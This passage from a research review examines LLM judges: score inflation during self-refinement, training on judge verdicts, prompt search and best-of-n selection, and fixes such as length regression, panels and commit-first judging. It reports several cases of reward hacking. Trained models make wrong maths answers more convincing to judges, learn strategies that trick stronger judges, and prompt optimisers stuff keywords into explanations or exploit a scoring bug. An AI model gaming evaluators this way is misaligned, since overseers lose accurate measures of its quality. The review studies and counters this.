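With four options and one ruled out, a random guess would correct a third of the wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% and Claude 37%. GPT-4o matched chance, while the Mistral and Llama models corrected only 17%, apparently because they repeated their wrong answers. All five models kept at least 97% of their correct answers, which was the main benefit for the weaker ones. Part of the gain was built into the test, since the same answer key supplied the signal and scored the results.

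Software tests can provide this kind of signal without an answer key. If a test shows that a function returns the wrong total for a known input, the writer learns something that rereading the code couldn't reveal. Pan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that iterative refinement significantly improved code, and Kim explicitly excludes code with unit tests from the negative conclusion about tables.

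*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a loop that translates ordinary language into formal logic and checks the result with a theorem prover, a program that accepts or rejects formal statements by fixed rules. The acceptance rate for the version the loop kept never fell from one step to the next, as the paper's theory predicted. On one benchmark of university mathematics, the rate hardly rose after the fourth step. A prover can accept a statement that means something different from the original, so the paper measures faithfulness to the original separately.

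A very simple check can work too. The word-count loop in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* cut the average difference in length between winning and losing summaries to about one word. The researchers argue that such narrow feedback leaves less room for the text to drift than open-ended criticism does. However, a word count does not measure whether the summaries became more accurate.

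The quality of the first draft also matters. Kim tried five other models as writers on 100 tables, with the same Gemini judge. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with an average TEDS of 0.57 and gained 0.09. Kimi K2.6 started at 0.86 and lost 0.06, and the other three showed no significant change. Weak drafts have more errors to fix and less correct work to spoil, so even an unreliable judge can help. Six models, counting the original, are too few to establish a rule. A team would also need some correct answers to know whether the loop was helping or hurting its own drafts.

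### Length, hedging and correctness in the same loop

To show the whole process of score inflation, a study would have to record the judge's score, the length, the hedging and the result of a fixed check for every draft. None of these experiments records all four, so researchers have shown the process only in parts. Xu and colleagues came close when they compared GPT-3.5's own estimates with a fixed check in the word-list task, but that comparison doesn't show what role length or confidence played.

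*ASTRA* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on faults in telecom equipment and uses a reference-free judge to send weak drafts back for more work. A separate LLM judge, which had the engineers' own analysis as a reference, scored every round from 0 to 5. The 674 reports that went through all the rounds grew by 19%, and their completeness rose from 4.26 to 4.36, but accuracy fell from 2.72 to 2.63 and technical depth from 4.36 to 3.83.

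The paper attributes the extra length to new evidence rather than padding. This is hard to reconcile with its explanation that the reports lost depth because revisions tended to replace error codes and parameter values with general explanation. The judge with the reference didn't give the longer reports higher overall scores; the score fell slightly, from 4.24 to 4.12. There was no fixed check on the diagnoses.

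*Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand, 2026) compared two teams of five AI agents that each wrote a market report on each of 43 laptops. In one team the manager could send work back for revision up to twice, and in the other it could only comment. Five LLM judges scored only the final reports. Code counted words and hedges and checked the stated specifications against the product listing.

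Revision lowered the judges' scores here. Reports from the teams that could order revisions averaged 4.62 out of 5 for usefulness, against 4.71 for the others, and also scored lower for conciseness. They were about as long as the others (1,046 words against 1,036) but had 53% more hedges per 1,000 words. The first drafts had shown no such difference. When a writer had to revise, it typically kept most of the text and added qualifications.

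The judges may have disliked the hedges, or something else that changed with them. Liao and colleagues found the opposite with research paragraphs, where qualifications raised the score. The judges' preferences may also not match what readers want. Two people compared the reports for 20 of the laptops. One usually preferred the report from the team without forced revision, and the other usually preferred the competing report.

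The fixed check couldn't show which reports were better, because 85 of the 86 stated every listed specification correctly. Revision had almost no specification errors to fix, and the check didn't cover the strategic advice, the part the judges scored differently.

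## What happens when a system is optimised against a judge's score?

The judge's score usually rises, but the answers may not improve. Developers can use the score to train a model, search for a better prompt, or pick the best of several answers. All three have produced both real gains and inflated scores. The real gains came mostly on tasks where the judge could reliably tell right answers from wrong ones.

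### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou tested what happens when a model learns from its own judgments. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, and each round of training had four steps:

1. The model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems.
2. The same model judged each answer, without a reference, on a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.
3. For each problem, the training code paired an accepted answer with a rejected one.
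4. Training changed the model's weights to make the accepted answer more likely and the rejected one less likely.

Zhou ran two rounds and repeated the experiment with three random seeds. An exact-match check then compared the model's final answers with the correct ones on all 1,319 test problems. The judge never saw the correct answers, and training never used them. The judge's pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%.

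Accuracy was this low because Zhou kept the model from writing out its reasoning by turning off its thinking mode and making it reply in a fixed format. When it can reason, Qwen3-4B solves 93% of these problems. Few people would use a model this way, but the restriction left plenty of wrong answers for the judge to accept. The judge-truth gap can't exceed the share of wrong answers. That share was about 79%, and the gap reached 73.5 points.

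To test whether training had only made the model a more lenient judge, Zhou had the original model judge wrong answers to 128 problems from before and after training. It accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones, so the answers themselves had become more convincing.

Length doesn't explain the change, because the wrong answers the judge accepted after training were shorter, on average, than those it accepted before. They were tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. The check covered length and structure but not tone, so more confident wording could still have contributed.

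A control run rewarded exact match instead of the judge's approval, with everything else the same. Training on the judge's verdicts raised the pass rate by 14 points and left accuracy flat. Training on exact match raised accuracy by 3 points and changed the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy by less than one point. The inflation therefore came from the judge's verdicts, not the training method.

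Zhou also gave the wrong answers to judges that had taken no part in the training.

| Judge | Share of wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |

Every judge, including those from other developers, accepted more wrong answers after the training. The increase was smallest for Llama, at 9 points. Evaluating the trained model with a different judge would have reduced the inflation but not removed it.

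The gap was much smaller when the model was usually right. Models allowed to write out their reasoning started at 76% to 88% accuracy, and the gap after training was 9 to 13 points. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, accuracy started at 89%, and the judge's pass rate after training was 4 points below true accuracy. The smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean the judge was stricter. In one run with written reasoning, it accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but only about one answer in six was wrong.

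Inflation also didn't appear in every run. When Zhou used Gemma 3 12B as both writer and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs, with no significant change in accuracy, and didn't rise in the other two. In the three inflated runs, the answers got longer, and the share that hit the length limit rose from 14% to at least 40%. Training on a judge's verdicts can therefore make accepted answers longer or shorter, depending on the model.

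### Training on another model's verdicts

Zhou's largest gap depended on suppressed reasoning, so a test with ordinary worked solutions is a useful comparison. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with eight judges, in 12 combinations. For each problem, the model wrote eight solutions and the judge estimated whether each was correct. Training favored solutions that scored above the average of the eight. The table shows the smaller model (0.5 billion parameters) before training and after 150 steps.

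| Judge used in training | Judge accepts: before | After | Accuracy: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% | 100% | 33% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 33% | 9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 91% | 33% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 94% | 33% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 33% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 88% | 33% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% | 33% |

Accuracy collapsed with the weakest judges, which came to accept nearly everything, and stayed the same with the best one. Across all 12 combinations, average accuracy never rose by more than 4 points during training, about one standard error.

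Judges that were better at separating right from wrong answers at the start of training tended to accept fewer wrong ones at the end (rank correlation −0.69). A judge's size only roughly predicted how many it would accept. Late in training, OLMo 2 7B accepted 89% of the small model's wrong solutions, while Qwen2.5 7B accepted 47%.

Wang also ran the same training with correct answers as the reward. The larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained 5.4 points of accuracy, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their verdicts. The smaller model showed no clear gain even with this reward, so the judges' verdicts can't fully explain its lack of progress. However, they did cause the collapses, because its accuracy didn't fall when the reward was correct.

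As in Zhou's experiment, the errors were fluent solutions that contained a mistake. In one combination where Wang compared lengths, the wrong solutions that the judge accepted averaged 186 tokens, and the others averaged 183.

Even exact match could have given a false impression of progress here. The share of correct solutions rose during training in 11 of the 12 combinations, but a model in training picks its words partly at random, and these models were becoming more consistent. After 50 steps with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the larger model's accuracy had risen by 23 points when it picked words partly at random, but by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error, when it always picked the likeliest word. Users who sample at random would notice the 23-point gain, but the model had hardly learned to solve new problems.

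These experiments used maths, where code can check the result. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied general instructions, most of which have no single correct answer. It used scores from a large open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for true quality, and trained smaller judges to imitate them. When the small judges scored answers immediately, models trained on those scores got higher and higher scores from the small judges, while their scores from gpt-oss-120b began to fall.

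Training with judges that reasoned before scoring raised the marks from gpt-oss-120b too, but when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that the models had learned to trick it, despite safeguards against this in its prompt. The same strategy worked on GPT-4.1. On the creative-writing part of a popular benchmark, it gave a Llama model with 8 billion parameters a win rate of about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. A high mark from a second, stronger judge is therefore weak evidence that the training worked.

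### Training that did improve the answers

Judge-driven training has worked on tasks where answers are easy to check. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7, for example, (7 × 3) − 2 makes 19. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B using verdicts from a fixed copy of itself, and used code to check whether its answers were actually correct.

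The researchers tried four prompts for the judge. With three of them, the model eventually found ways to get wrong answers accepted, and its true score suffered. With the fourth and most explicit prompt, performance rose by about 20% over the baseline, the same as when code supplied the reward. So an LLM judge can replace a fixed check during training, but here the researchers needed the fixed check to identify the safe prompt.

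Simonds and colleagues also trained the model on about 9,000 generated calculus problems. It then scored 43% on the qualifying exam for MIT's Integration Bee, which they report as an 8% improvement. They checked the final answers by hand, so the judge's leniency can't explain the gain, but the exam has only 20 problems, so 8% is fewer than two problems.

With GPT-4o as the judge, another model with 7 billion parameters went from 50% to 67% on the exam, although GPT-4o itself scored only 42%. A judge can apparently help train a model that is better at the task than the judge is. This is plausible for integrals, because checking an answer by differentiating it is usually easier than finding it.

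The judges in these experiments saw only the final answer, while the judge in Zhou's experiment also saw the model's steps, which could make a wrong answer look right. Seeing the steps may matter as much as how hard the answer is to check, but no experiment here separates their effects.

### Searching for a better prompt

Prompt search changes a system's instructions but not the model's weights. An optimizer, usually another language model, rewrites the prompt, runs the system on a set of test cases and keeps the version that scores best.

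*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a field report by the engineer Vansh Wahi, describes two optimisation runs that went wrong. In one, an AI agent checked contract clauses for policy violations and explained its decisions. An LLM judge compared each explanation with one written by a human reviewer. The judge weighted certain keywords heavily, and the optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a standard preamble full of them. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding violations.

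This judge had a human explanation to compare against, so a reference doesn't prevent the problem if the judge matches words instead of meaning. The figures come from single runs on fewer than 20 cases, but rerunning an unchanged set usually moved the result by at most one case, so chance is unlikely to explain a rise of 57 points.

In the other incident, the optimizer was rewriting the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The goal was to reduce the judge's mean absolute error, which is the average distance between its ratings and a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the entire scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then wrote prose with no ratings, and the evaluation code filled in a 3 for each missing rating. The error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system promoted the broken prompt. A person noticed the problem later.

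A constant 3 can beat a real judge because it is never more than two points off. Suppose three pieces of code deserve 2, 3 and 4, and a generous judge gives them 4, 4 and 5. The judge is off by 1.33 on average, and the constant 3 by 0.67. The faulty score in this incident was a deterministic metric, computed by fixed code from ratings that didn't exist. Wahi includes the incident to show that an optimizer will exploit a flaw anywhere in the scoring process, not just in the judge.

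Both incidents come from one company's systems and one family of models. In a broader test, prompt search with a judge did improve results. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) compared prompts in pairs. Llama 3.3 70B answered the same question with each prompt, then judged which answer was better without access to the correct answer. The search focused on pairs where it was still uncertain which prompt was better, and regularly added new variations of the leading prompt.

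The researchers then scored the winning prompts against the true answers to separate test questions. They compared five methods that used no correct answers, including their own and a baseline with no special prompt, on 16 reasoning tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Their method was the most accurate on 13 tasks, but at least seven of those wins were by two points or less, well within the variation between runs. A few wins were large, such as on a task about working out who is lying, where its accuracy was 94%, compared with 86% for the next best method and 77% with no special prompt.

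The search did less well where the judge was weak. On questions about geometric shapes, Llama was only slightly better than chance at choosing the right answer when two answers differed. The winning prompt was 11 points less accurate than the prompt the researchers would have picked using correct answers. Replacing the judge with Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved the result. Wu and colleagues also report gains on open-ended questions, but Llama itself scored those answers, using a reference answer.

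The judge had a different task in each source. In Wu and colleagues' search, when two prompts led to different multiple-choice answers, the judge had to pick the correct one. It compared the quality of the reasoning only when the answers were the same, so a well-phrased explanation could still decide those comparisons. In the contract case, the score that rose covered only the explanation.

### Choosing the best of several answers

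Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers, known as best-of-n selection, changes neither the model nor the prompt. Landesberg measures its success by recovery:

recovery = (quality of the judge's choice − quality of a random choice) / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice).

A recovery of 0% means the judge did no better than chance, and 100% means it always found the best answer. In the main test, with four answers per prompt, GPT-5 as the judge had a recovery of only 21%, despite a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels.

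Tied scores were one reason. GPT-5 could give any score from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. If four answers have true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge gives them all the same score, the system has to choose at random, and the expected quality of its choice is 0.74.

Asking the judge to compare two answers directly removed most of the ties. On 7,000 pairs, recovery rose from 21% when the judge scored each answer separately to 61% when it compared them directly. This task was easier than the main test because the judge had only two answers to choose from and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad one. Still, both methods were tested on the same pairs, so the improvement is real for choices between two answers.

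The benefit of comparing answers in pairs may not carry over to larger sets. When Landesberg compared every pair among four answers, recovery was lower than when each answer was marked separately. It was 69% rather than 80% for GPT-5, and 12% rather than 26% for GPT-4.1 mini. These tests covered only 40 and 100 prompts, and GPT-5's 80% is so far above its 21% in the main test that the two figures clearly aren't comparable.

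The choice of judge made a large difference. Landesberg tested five more judges on 500 prompts, using separate marks.

| Judge | Correlation across all answers | Correlation among answers to the same prompt | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 48% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 19% |

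All five did better than a random choice, so selecting with a judge improves results by this measure. The reference labels only estimate quality, but selection also worked on maths problems with known answers, where recovery was about 30%.

Tests with obviously bad answers can make a judge look much better than it is. When Landesberg added an obviously bad answer to each set in the main test, the correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21% to 67%. The judge was no better at choosing among the four original answers. A team that wants to use a judge on successive drafts should therefore test it on answers of similar quality.

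Recovery measures how much real improvement a judge finds, but not how far the judge's scores overstate that improvement. Zhou measured the overstatement in the test with 16 programs per problem, where it reached 59 points for the chosen programs. Zhou later gave the same programs to other judges and found that the result depended heavily on the judge's instructions. Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate for the programs it chose was 11 points below the true rate with strict instructions and 72 points above it with lenient ones.

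### Selection and revision together

Some systems combine selection with rewriting. In *Evolution without an Oracle*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 nano write four candidate solutions to each task. GPT-4o checked them against a list of specific requirements, such as a chart having a title, and suggested fixes. The better half went on to the next round, along with new versions based on them, for up to three rounds.

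On software projects, the final versions met 61.9% of the requirements, compared with 39.9% for the best of three existing systems. The best first drafts met 48.5%, so about 13 points of the 22-point difference came from the later rounds. On difficult writing instructions, the share of responses that met every constraint rose from 72% for a single attempt to 95%. Those responses were slightly shorter on average than the single attempts (1,987 characters against 2,025), so a preference for length can't explain the gain.

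These are large improvements, but they are weaker evidence than the results on Countdown or BIG-Bench Hard. Zhao and colleagues used the system's own judge to score two of their four benchmarks, and they describe no independent check for the software projects or the writing instructions. If GPT-4o wrongly marks a requirement as met, nothing prompts the system to fix the response, and the same error can raise the final score.

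The share of software projects that met all their requirements fell from 3.6% to 1.8% over the rounds, while one of the existing systems reached 5.5%. The drop probably reflects a single project, which is too little evidence to show that the later rounds did harm.

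## Can the judge itself be corrected?

The judge can be partly corrected. A regression can remove much of the effect of length from a leaderboard, and a judge accepts far fewer wrong answers if it has to work out its own answer first. But these corrections need conditions that many tasks don't meet, such as a single right answer. New instructions and extra judges can be used on almost any task, but neither reliably removes a preference for longer or more convincing answers.

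### Subtracting the effect of length

One approach leaves the judge alone and adjusts its verdicts afterwards. Dubois and colleagues did this for AlpacaEval with a logistic regression. It models the chance that the judge prefers model m to the baseline b on instruction x as

P(m wins) = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ·tanh(ΔL/σ) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)·γ_x].

The first term is the overall difference in quality between the two models, and the last allows for instructions that suit one model better than the other. In the middle term, which covers length, ΔL is how much longer m's answer is, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ measures how closely the verdicts on this model follow length. The tanh function levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one.

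Setting the middle term to zero and averaging over all instructions gives the *length-controlled win rate*. It estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. The table shows how win rates changed when the researchers asked models for concise or detailed answers.

| Model | Concise answers: raw | Corrected | Detailed answers: raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
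| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
| GPT-4 (older version) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 23.2% | 33.8% |

The correction cut GPT-4 Turbo's range from 41 points to 10 and almost eliminated Mixtral's. The older GPT-4 still gained 12 points by going from concise to detailed answers, down from 14. Some of that gain may be fair, since a concise answer can leave out something useful.

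The correction also created a new way to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression attributed the losses to length and predicted 25.9% at equal length. Adding a penalty on large values of φ lowered this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw figure.

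More fundamentally, the regression can't separate padding from useful detail. Suppose φ is 0.8 and a model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, with the other terms at zero. The length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, so the judge picks the longer answer 65% of the time. The correction brings this back to 50%, even if half of the advantage came from useful extra facts and the fair figure would be about 58%.

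This method has trouble with reflection loops. The regression can separate length from quality only if the difference in length varies from one instruction to the next. If revision makes nearly every answer about three times as long, the data can't distinguish their effects. Because of the penalty on φ, the regression would probably attribute much of the gain to quality.

Human ratings allow a finer correction. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) is a tutorial on using language models to rate how appropriately language learners phrase requests. It regresses the gap between the judge's score and the human score on length. Using the gap removes any credit that people also give to longer answers, so the regression measures only the judge's extra preference for length. In the tutorial's simulated data, each additional standard deviation of length, about 10 words, widened the gap by 0.23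 points, a bias that the tutorial's earlier checks on the same scores had missed. The bias was built into the simulation, so the example shows that the method can detect one but doesn't show how large it is in practice.

Adding a length term to the regression doesn't correct for tone. Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include features for other biases, and a count of hedges could serve as one for tone. But someone has to think of each feature and measure it, and a count can't distinguish necessary hedges from unnecessary ones. Correcting one bias may also leave others intact. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that controlling for length left judges' preference for their own outputs virtually unchanged.

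### Changing the judge's instructions

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik compared a plain request for a verdict with several alternatives. The main ones were:

- **Order swap:** ask twice with the answers in opposite orders, and declare a tie if the verdicts differ.
- **Rubric:** score both answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning.
- **Stepwise reasoning:** write an analysis before giving the verdict.
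- **Combined:** use the rubric and the reasoning in one prompt, and ask in both orders.

Soumik tested them on 400 MT-Bench pairs with human votes and on 200 pairs from LLMBar, where one response is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal. Soumik also reran the length test on the judges with expanded answers, where a positive score means the judge preferred the longer answer. The table compares the plain prompt with the combined one.

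| Judge | MT-Bench agreement: plain | Combined | LLMBar agreement: plain | Combined | Length bias: plain | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 78.0% | −0.12 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 81.0% | +0.24 | +0.36 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 53.5% | +0.44 | +0.56 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 65.3% | −0.04 | +0.28 |
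| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% | +0.40 | +0.32 |

The combined prompt clearly improved agreement with people for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and probably for Llama. It also moved four of the five judges towards the longer answer. A team that checked only agreement would have adopted the prompt without noticing this shift. Soumik found no strategy that reduced length bias across all the judges, and suggests that elaborate prompts may make a longer answer seem more thorough. Tapwal and colleagues similarly found that judging by criteria increased the preference for assertive summaries.

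Some of the gain on MT-Bench may come from ties rather than better judgment. The human label was a tie in 24% of those pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a tie in only 4% with the plain prompt. Swapping the order of the answers turned its inconsistent verdicts into ties, and the combined prompt raised its share of ties to 16%. On LLMBar, where a tie is always wrong, the order swap alone lowered every judge's score, by 11 points for GPT-4o.

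Stepwise reasoning was the safest single change. It raised Claude's LLMBar score from 74% to 87% and didn't noticeably hurt any judge on either benchmark. It also weakened the preference for markdown, from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude and from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A more direct remedy for the formatting preference is to put both answers in the same format before the judge sees them, which Soumik recommends but didn't test.

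Wahi had less success with rubrics. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes six rounds of work on a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 and whose main fault was leniency. One backend service allocated memory inside a busy loop and never released it, which eventually crashes the program. The judge gave it 4 for robustness and praised its conventional naming, while the human expert gave it 1. A library had live credentials in its code and silently discarded every error. The judge also gave it 4 and called the error handling defensive. The judge's comments covered the relevant code but got its effect wrong, so telling it to look more carefully probably wouldn't have helped.

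In each round, Wahi compared the judge's ratings with reference ratings for 54 code directories.

| Round | Change | Exact agreement | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of each score | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for backend memory leaks | 46.3% | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for a frontend leak | 42.6% | 0.72 |
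| 6 | Rationale before the score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rewriting the rubric left the number of exact matches between 23 and 25. Round 6 kept the rubric's wording and only made the judge write its rationale before its score, and the matches rose from 23 to 28. A language model generates text in order, so a score written first can't depend on the rationale, and the rationale then tends to justify the score. This might also explain why the checks in round 4 didn't help, if the score still came before the rationale.

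Five directories is a small gain, though. The results come from single runs with one family of models, although rerunning an unchanged test usually moved the result by at most one case. The reference ratings are a bigger problem, because senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 directories. A model tuned to match those engineers rated the other 39, so for most of the test Wahi was measuring agreement with another model, and a judge can agree with that model by sharing its mistakes.

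The final prompt matched the human ratings on 80% of a 15-directory subset used for tuning, compared with 51.9% on the full set. Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting to the small subset. If the subset was the same 15 directories that the engineers rated, some of the drop could instead come from the switch to ratings made by a model.

Other changes to the procedure make a judge more consistent without making it less biased. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) has judges score on a finer scale, such as 100 points instead of 5, then averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. Two answers that would both have received a 4 might now get 3.9 and 4.3. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs where the scores contradicted a direct comparison fell from 23.3% to 14.9%.

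They also used the model's probabilities to settle direct comparisons. Inconsistent sets of verdicts, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, fell from 15.2% to 4.4%. Landesberg found that judges often gave drafts identical marks, so finer scores could help a loop choose among them. But a judge that always picks the longer answer is perfectly consistent, so the method wouldn't reveal that bias.

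### Stronger judges and larger panels

Using a stronger model as the judge can reduce some of the bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested eight judges on LLMBar with a fixed string of harmless padding. Its measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. But meaningless padding is easier to spot than Soumik's fluent expansions.

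Taking several votes from one judge adds little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. Yang and colleagues estimated that the errors in repeated votes correlated at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and at 0.94 or more for the Qwen judges. Mixing different models helps more, but less than it would if their errors were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the majority label as correct. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

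n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)·r),

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With k = 9 and r = 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise it above 1/r, or about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for the best single judge. If the judges had made their errors independently, the vote would have been right about 94% of the time. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Weighting the votes by each judge's accuracy, or using a more elaborate statistical method, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's actual accuracy and the accuracy predicted for independent errors.

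A panel can still be a sensible choice when a team lacks the labeled examples it needs to know which judge is best. Kohli cites earlier work in which panels of small models outperformed a single large judge. A panel can also average out individual models' quirks, but not a preference that its members share.

Suppose half of a system's wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 50% of the wrong answers. If their errors were unrelated, all three would accept the same wrong answer 12.5% of the time. Because plausible answers tend to fool all three, they do so 36.5% of the time. A majority vote accepts 50%, the same as one judge. If training then makes every wrong answer look plausible, the unanimous panel accepts 73% and the majority vote 97%.

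Zhou proves more generally that if every judge is more likely to accept an answer that looks more plausible, so is any panel whose voting rule never counts an acceptance against an answer. Majority voting, unanimous voting and averaging are all such rules.

Zhou's results fit this account. In the self-play experiment, the strictest possible panel accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B all accepted it. In one run, this panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% afterwards. If the three judges had made their errors independently, they would all have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers. The panel also accepted only about 64% of the correct answers after training, so its approval had become nearly uninformative. Over three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after training.

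Zhou also trained a model directly on the panel's verdicts. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not used in the training, accepted 85% of wrong answers, up from 56%.

Panels of judges are more useful when the model they grade hasn't been trained against them. When Qwen3-1.7B wrote programs without such training, individual judges accepted 26% to 60% of the incorrect ones. A panel that required all three of its judges to agree accepted 16%.

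### Making the judge answer first

All of those judges started from the candidate's answer. Zhou told the judge to recompute the solution independently and to reject the answer if it was unsure, but after the self-play training, Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. Zhou then made it write its own answer after the words "My answer:" before comparing the two. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, even though the candidate's answer was still visible.

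Simple reasoning explains the low rate. A judge that picks its answer independently and accepts only exact matches can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its own error rate:

FPR ≤ 1 − (the judge's accuracy on those problems).

Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of these problems, so the limit is about 7%. The recomputing judge exceeded that limit tenfold, so it wasn't really solving the problems independently. It was apparently adjusting its working to fit the answer it had been given, as GPT-4 did with the bookshop problem. Zheng and colleagues used an early form of the same remedy, in which GPT-4 wrote reference solutions beforehand.

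The comparison between 71.9% and 1.2% used only 128 problems, but a larger test supports it. When Qwen3-4B solved all 1,319 test problems without seeing the candidate answers, it accepted about 1% of the wrong ones and 97% of the correct ones. The same method reduced Llama 3.1 8B's false-positive rate to 3.5%. When used as a training reward, the blind version accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This kept the score from inflating, but accuracy also stayed roughly flat in this experiment.

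Having the judge commit to its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. When Zhou chose the best of 16 programs with Qwen3-8B as the judge, committing first cut the judge-truth gap from 38 points to 23. With the weaker Qwen3-1.7B, the gap grew from 59 points to 64 because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also can't catch mistakes that the writer and the judge share.

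The method also requires a final answer that the judge can match exactly. Two good blog posts won't match, so the judge can't use a mismatch to assess quality. Zhou suggests that a judge could commit to a rubric or executable tests instead, but leaves this for future work. For now, commit-first judging doesn't apply to much of the open-ended writing that people most need LLM judges for.

### Showing the judge the source

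A judge can also make mistakes because it lacks the material it needs. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that its three source passages didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. The reply was careful and well written, and nothing in its wording revealed that it was wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash found no error in three separate runs. When it also received the passages, it identified one that gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

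They then tested three judges on 1,100 claims that people had labeled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of unsupported claims that the judge flags and the share of supported claims that it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score about 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it.

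Giving the judge the document was almost certain to help, because nobody can reliably say whether a document they haven't seen supports a claim. The more useful finding is that a better model didn't make up for a missing document. The best judge without the document did far worse than the worst judge with it, even though Opus cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini.

Teams often have a reference answer and might give the judge that instead. Whether this helps depends on the task. The table shows Gemini's balanced accuracy on sentences from news summaries, where the source is the article, and on factual questions, where the source is a supporting text.

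| Judge receives | News summaries | Factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Source | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source and reference | 0.618 | 0.90 |

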